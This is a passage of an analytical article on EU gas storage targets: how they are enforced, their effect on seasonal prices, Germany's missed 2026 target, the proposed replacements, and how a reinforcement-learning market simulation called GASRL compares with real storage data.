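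A member state that misses the gas storage target faces the same procedure as one that breaks any other EU law, with no set charge for each missing unit of gas. The Commission can take the state to the Court of Justice, which can order a payment if the state ignores a first judgment. Judges base the payment on how serious the breach is, how long it lasts and what the country can afford. The 2022 storage law added a quicker route, in which the Commission first recommends measures and can order the state to act if there is no real improvement within a month.

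A storage company faces only the measures its own government imposes, and these need not be fines. For example, Kennedy (2026) reported at the start of October, in *Panic and capitulation won't save Europe*, that Germany had ordered the state-owned gas company SEFE to fill storage sites.

GASRL's storage weight therefore stands for a government that makes sure storage is full by whatever means it has. It is not an estimate of a fine. Germany missed its own target by about 8.5 percentage points of capacity in 2026. In GASRL, a shortfall of that size carries a penalty of 1,255, more than 400 times the cost of filling the whole store at a price of 1.

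### Summer prices and the profit from storage

A storage company profits from the gap between summer and winter prices, and critics of a fixed target argue that the target narrows this gap. Sellers know that somebody has to buy before the deadline at almost any price, so they can charge more in summer. The extra stored gas then lowers the winter price.

A small shift in prices can remove the profit from storing gas. Suppose gas costs 1.00 in summer and 1.10 in winter. At GASRL's storage and interest rates, keeping a unit for six months costs about 0.045, which leaves a profit of 0.055. If the target raises the summer price to 1.04 and lowers the winter price to 1.06, the company loses about 0.026 per unit. The average price is 1.05 in both cases, so the unchanged average price in GASRL doesn't show that the critics are wrong.

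In early 2025 the gap in European futures reversed, and gas for summer delivery cost more than gas for the following winter. Companies that buy only for profit would not fill storage at such prices, so the reversal suggests that traders expected somebody to buy at a loss. But they may also have expected new supplies to arrive by winter, so the reversal doesn't show how much the target affected prices.

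Many critics of the target have a stake in the matter. Balaconi and colleagues note that governments and market participants have criticised it for inflating summer prices and for burdening countries with large storage sites. Rzeczpospolita's *Bruksela odpowiada na apele państw UE. Gaz ma być tańszy* (2026) likewise attributes the claim that it raises prices to some member states. When the European Parliament announced the 2025 deal on looser rules, its lead negotiator, Borys Budka, said the revision was meant "above all to bring Europe's gas prices down". None of these statements includes an estimate of how much the target added to the price.

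There is little independent evidence. *Assessing the Impact of Storage Obligations on the EU Gas Market* (Fernández-Blanco Carramolino, Giaccaria and colleagues, 2023) used METIS, an energy-system simulator, to model the whole EU market. According to Balaconi and colleagues, it follows market conditions under many combinations of uncertain inputs. This usefully complements GASRL, which models a single country with a single set of market parameters. But both are simulations, so agreement between them would show only that different assumptions lead to similar answers.

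The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and programmes, examined the response to the 2022 crisis in its special report 09/2024, comparing a sample of member states with different gas supplies and exposure to the crisis. It concluded that the EU's framework had helped countries respond, but that nobody could demonstrate the impact of some crisis measures. The European Commission was more confident about storage in 2025, when it proposed extending the target by two years and wrote that its own assessment had confirmed a positive effect on security of supply.

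Such an effect is hard to isolate because gas demand also changed. Around the first winter under the target, between August 2022 and March 2023, EU countries cut their demand by 18%, according to a 2026 paper by the European Commission. Lower demand leaves more gas to store in autumn and makes a winter shortage less likely, so it would have improved both figures even without a storage rule.

### The 2026 shortfall

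EU gas storage was only 28% full when the 2026 filling season began, according to Euronews' *EU faces tougher gas storage refill task as winter looms* (2026). Countries had to add 62 percentage points before winter to meet a 90% target. By 1 November they had added about 47, bringing storage to about 75%.

GASRL's equations show roughly how much a low start matters. Suppose its store is 28% full at the start of April, supply stays at 1 and demand at 0.82 until the end of October, and smoothed prices begin at 1. If the operator keeps the price at 1, the store ends 70% full. To reach 90%, the operator has to keep the price at about 2.3 for all seven months. To reach 80%, the minimum in the 2025 law for an ordinary country in a difficult year, the operator needs a price of only about 1.6. Such comparisons are probably the most useful thing this kind of model can offer a rule-maker, because they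 show how much an exception would lower the price needed to meet the target.

The real market had also lost supply. In *«Winter is coming»*, Ulvin (2026) reported that the war the United States and Israel fought against Iran had disrupted energy markets, and that the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for liquefied natural gas (LNG), was still closed in late September. A month later, in *EU-top om energikrise*, Martinsen (2026) described a sharp recent rise in prices and quoted the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, as calling the situation serious. Jørgensen did not expect a problem with security of supply but warned against neglecting it.

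Germany was further behind than the EU average. Its storage was about 61.5% full at the start of November, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany widely misses winter gas storage target, fuelling calls for mandatory filling* (2026). The national target of around 70% is an average of two requirements, 80% for most sites and 45% for six others. By 2 December, the day after the EU's two-month window closed, storage had fallen to about 51% in Germany and about 64% in the EU, the Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported.

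The storage industry, the government and the regulator disagreed about how much this mattered. INES, the German storage operators' association, argued that the miss showed that future winters need more binding rules. Clean Energy Wire points out that INES's members would benefit from such rules. The economy ministry replied that the low level did not endanger supply, because security also depends on imports, other precautions and how fast gas leaves storage. Klaus Müller, who heads the grid regulator BNetzA, said that storage targets were no longer essential for secure supply but that low stocks could raise prices.

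INES and the gas grid operators also pointed out that as a storage site empties, its pressure drops and gas comes out more slowly. A half-empty site may therefore be unable to deliver enough on a very cold day in February, even though it still holds plenty of gas. The *GIE EU Underground Storage Outlook Final report* (2026), which the European storage industry commissioned from Compass Lexecon and Artelys, therefore treats the volume of stored gas and the rate of withdrawal as separate needs. GASRL does not model this slowdown, and its operator can withdraw the entire stock in a single month, so the model may understate how much a fuller store helps.

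Germany missed its storage target partly by choice. The government had long resisted calls to intervene because it expected intervention to raise consumer prices. It behaved much like an operator under a low penalty weight. But even a country doing everything it could would have struggled in 2026, so we can't tell from the stock figures alone how much of the gap came from unwillingness to act.

### What would replace the target

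The Commission's proposal of 2 December would let the 90% target expire at the end of 2027 and give gas suppliers more of the responsibility (Προκοπίου, 2026, *Φυσικό αέριο*, on the Cypriot news site Philenews). Suppliers already have to secure enough gas for protected customers, mainly households, and the proposal would strengthen this "supply standard". They could meet it with stored gas, import contracts, options to buy, or agreements with customers to use less. A supplier that then had to import more in winter would bear the risk itself.

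Governments could still impose their own storage obligations, provided these did not distort the market or weaken a neighbour's security. If the EU declared an alert, the Commission could activate emergency storage measures and pool countries' demand for gas. Jørgensen presented the change as the end of a uniform solution imposed from above, not as a retreat from storage. The Commission justifies the change by arguing that Europe now uses less gas and can import more LNG.

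*EU rethinks mandatory gas storage as early cold exposes energy security gaps* (Oren, 2026) reports that an earlier draft of the standard required each country to be able to supply households through seven days of extreme cold, thirty days of higher demand, or a similar period without a major supplier. Ben McWilliams, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, made much the same argument as the Commission, telling the same outlet that dropping the targets could make economic sense as LNG capacity grows. Oren objects that an import terminal doesn't guarantee a cargo, since a long cold spell could send many countries to the same sellers at once.

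Under the proposal, the penalty term would measure the shortfall in household supply during a hypothetical emergency instead of the shortfall in stock. In GASRL's units, suppose that January demand is 1.3, that households account for half of it, and that the largest supplier normally provides 0.4 of the month's supply of 1. If that supplier fails for a month, 0.6 units still arrive and households need 0.65, so a stock of 0.05 would meet the standard. Supplying every customer would take a stock of 0.7. Such a standard can be much looser than a filling target, depending on whom it protects and for how long.

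GASRL would also need a different agent, because its operator can only set a price and manage gas storage, while a supplier under the new standard would choose between storage, contracts and reducing demand. The model would have to include the chance that contracted gas fails to arrive. Otherwise the agent would learn to meet the standard with the cheapest contracts, however unreliable they were.

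Germany plans a different replacement. A leaked draft from the economy ministry would abolish the national filling targets by the end of March 2027 and create a strategic reserve for use only in supply crises, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy industry welcomes plans for national gas crisis reserve for Germany* (2026). The draft mentions a reserve of 24 terawatt hours, roughly a tenth of the country's storage capacity. INES welcomed the plan.

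A reserve needs no penalty term, because a modeller can set aside gas that the agent cannot sell. A reserve also prevents a company from filling its store for the inspection and emptying it the next day. But a company that expects the state to release gas in a shortage has less to gain from holding its own. Part of the reserve could therefore replace commercial stocks instead of adding to them, and a modeller could estimate how much by adding a reserve to GASRL.

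### Testing the simulation against the record

German gas stocks fell as the rules loosened, as we would expect from GASRL. The table shows the November levels INES published alongside other changes in the same years.

| 1 November | German storage | Storage rules | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | Close to full | EU target of 80%, then 90% | Loss of most Russian pipeline gas, lower demand |
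| 2025 | 75% | Lower German targets, looser EU law | EU plan to end Russian gas imports |
| 2026 | 61.5% | German target of about 70% | Iran war, low stocks in spring |

The 75% in 2025 is close to the 73% that GASRL's baseline operator chose, but probably by coincidence, since GASRL models Italy, while German companies still had a target. The fall to 61.5% can't be attributed to the rules either, because the war made gas scarce in the same year.

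The record is relevant to GASRL's assumption that the operator complies. A rule-maker who used GASRL's regulated operator as a forecast would have expected gas stores to be full in 2026.

GASRL and the critics of the target agree that it lowers profit. In the simulation, the regulated operator earned less than the baseline operator, and in the real market, storing gas at the futures prices of early 2025 would have lost money. Nobody can check the size of the effect from these facts, because Balaconi and colleagues don't say how much profit was lost and real companies also received orders and public support. The simulated average price and the slight rise in volatility are even harder to check, because two wars moved European gas prices far more than a storage rule plausibly could.

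GASRL's main result, fewer market failures under large shocks, remained untested in early December 2026, with most of the winter still to come. Even a winter without shortages would not show that the missing gas was unnecessary, because mild weather or plentiful LNG could also prevent them. The real shock also differs from those in GASRL, where a supply shock loses more than 80% of its size within six months, while the closure of a major shipping route can last as long as the conflict behind it.

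Comparisons within a single year would give better evidence, because the war and the world gas price affect every site at once. In Germany, researchers could check whether the sites with the 80% requirement filled further than the six with 45%, and whether the difference appeared only after the requirements diverged. The government did not assign the requirements at random, so physical differences between the sites could explain part of any gap. Such a study could show how much gas a target adds to storage. Researchers would still need a model to estimate how many shortages that gas prevents, because severe shortages are too rare to provide enough data.
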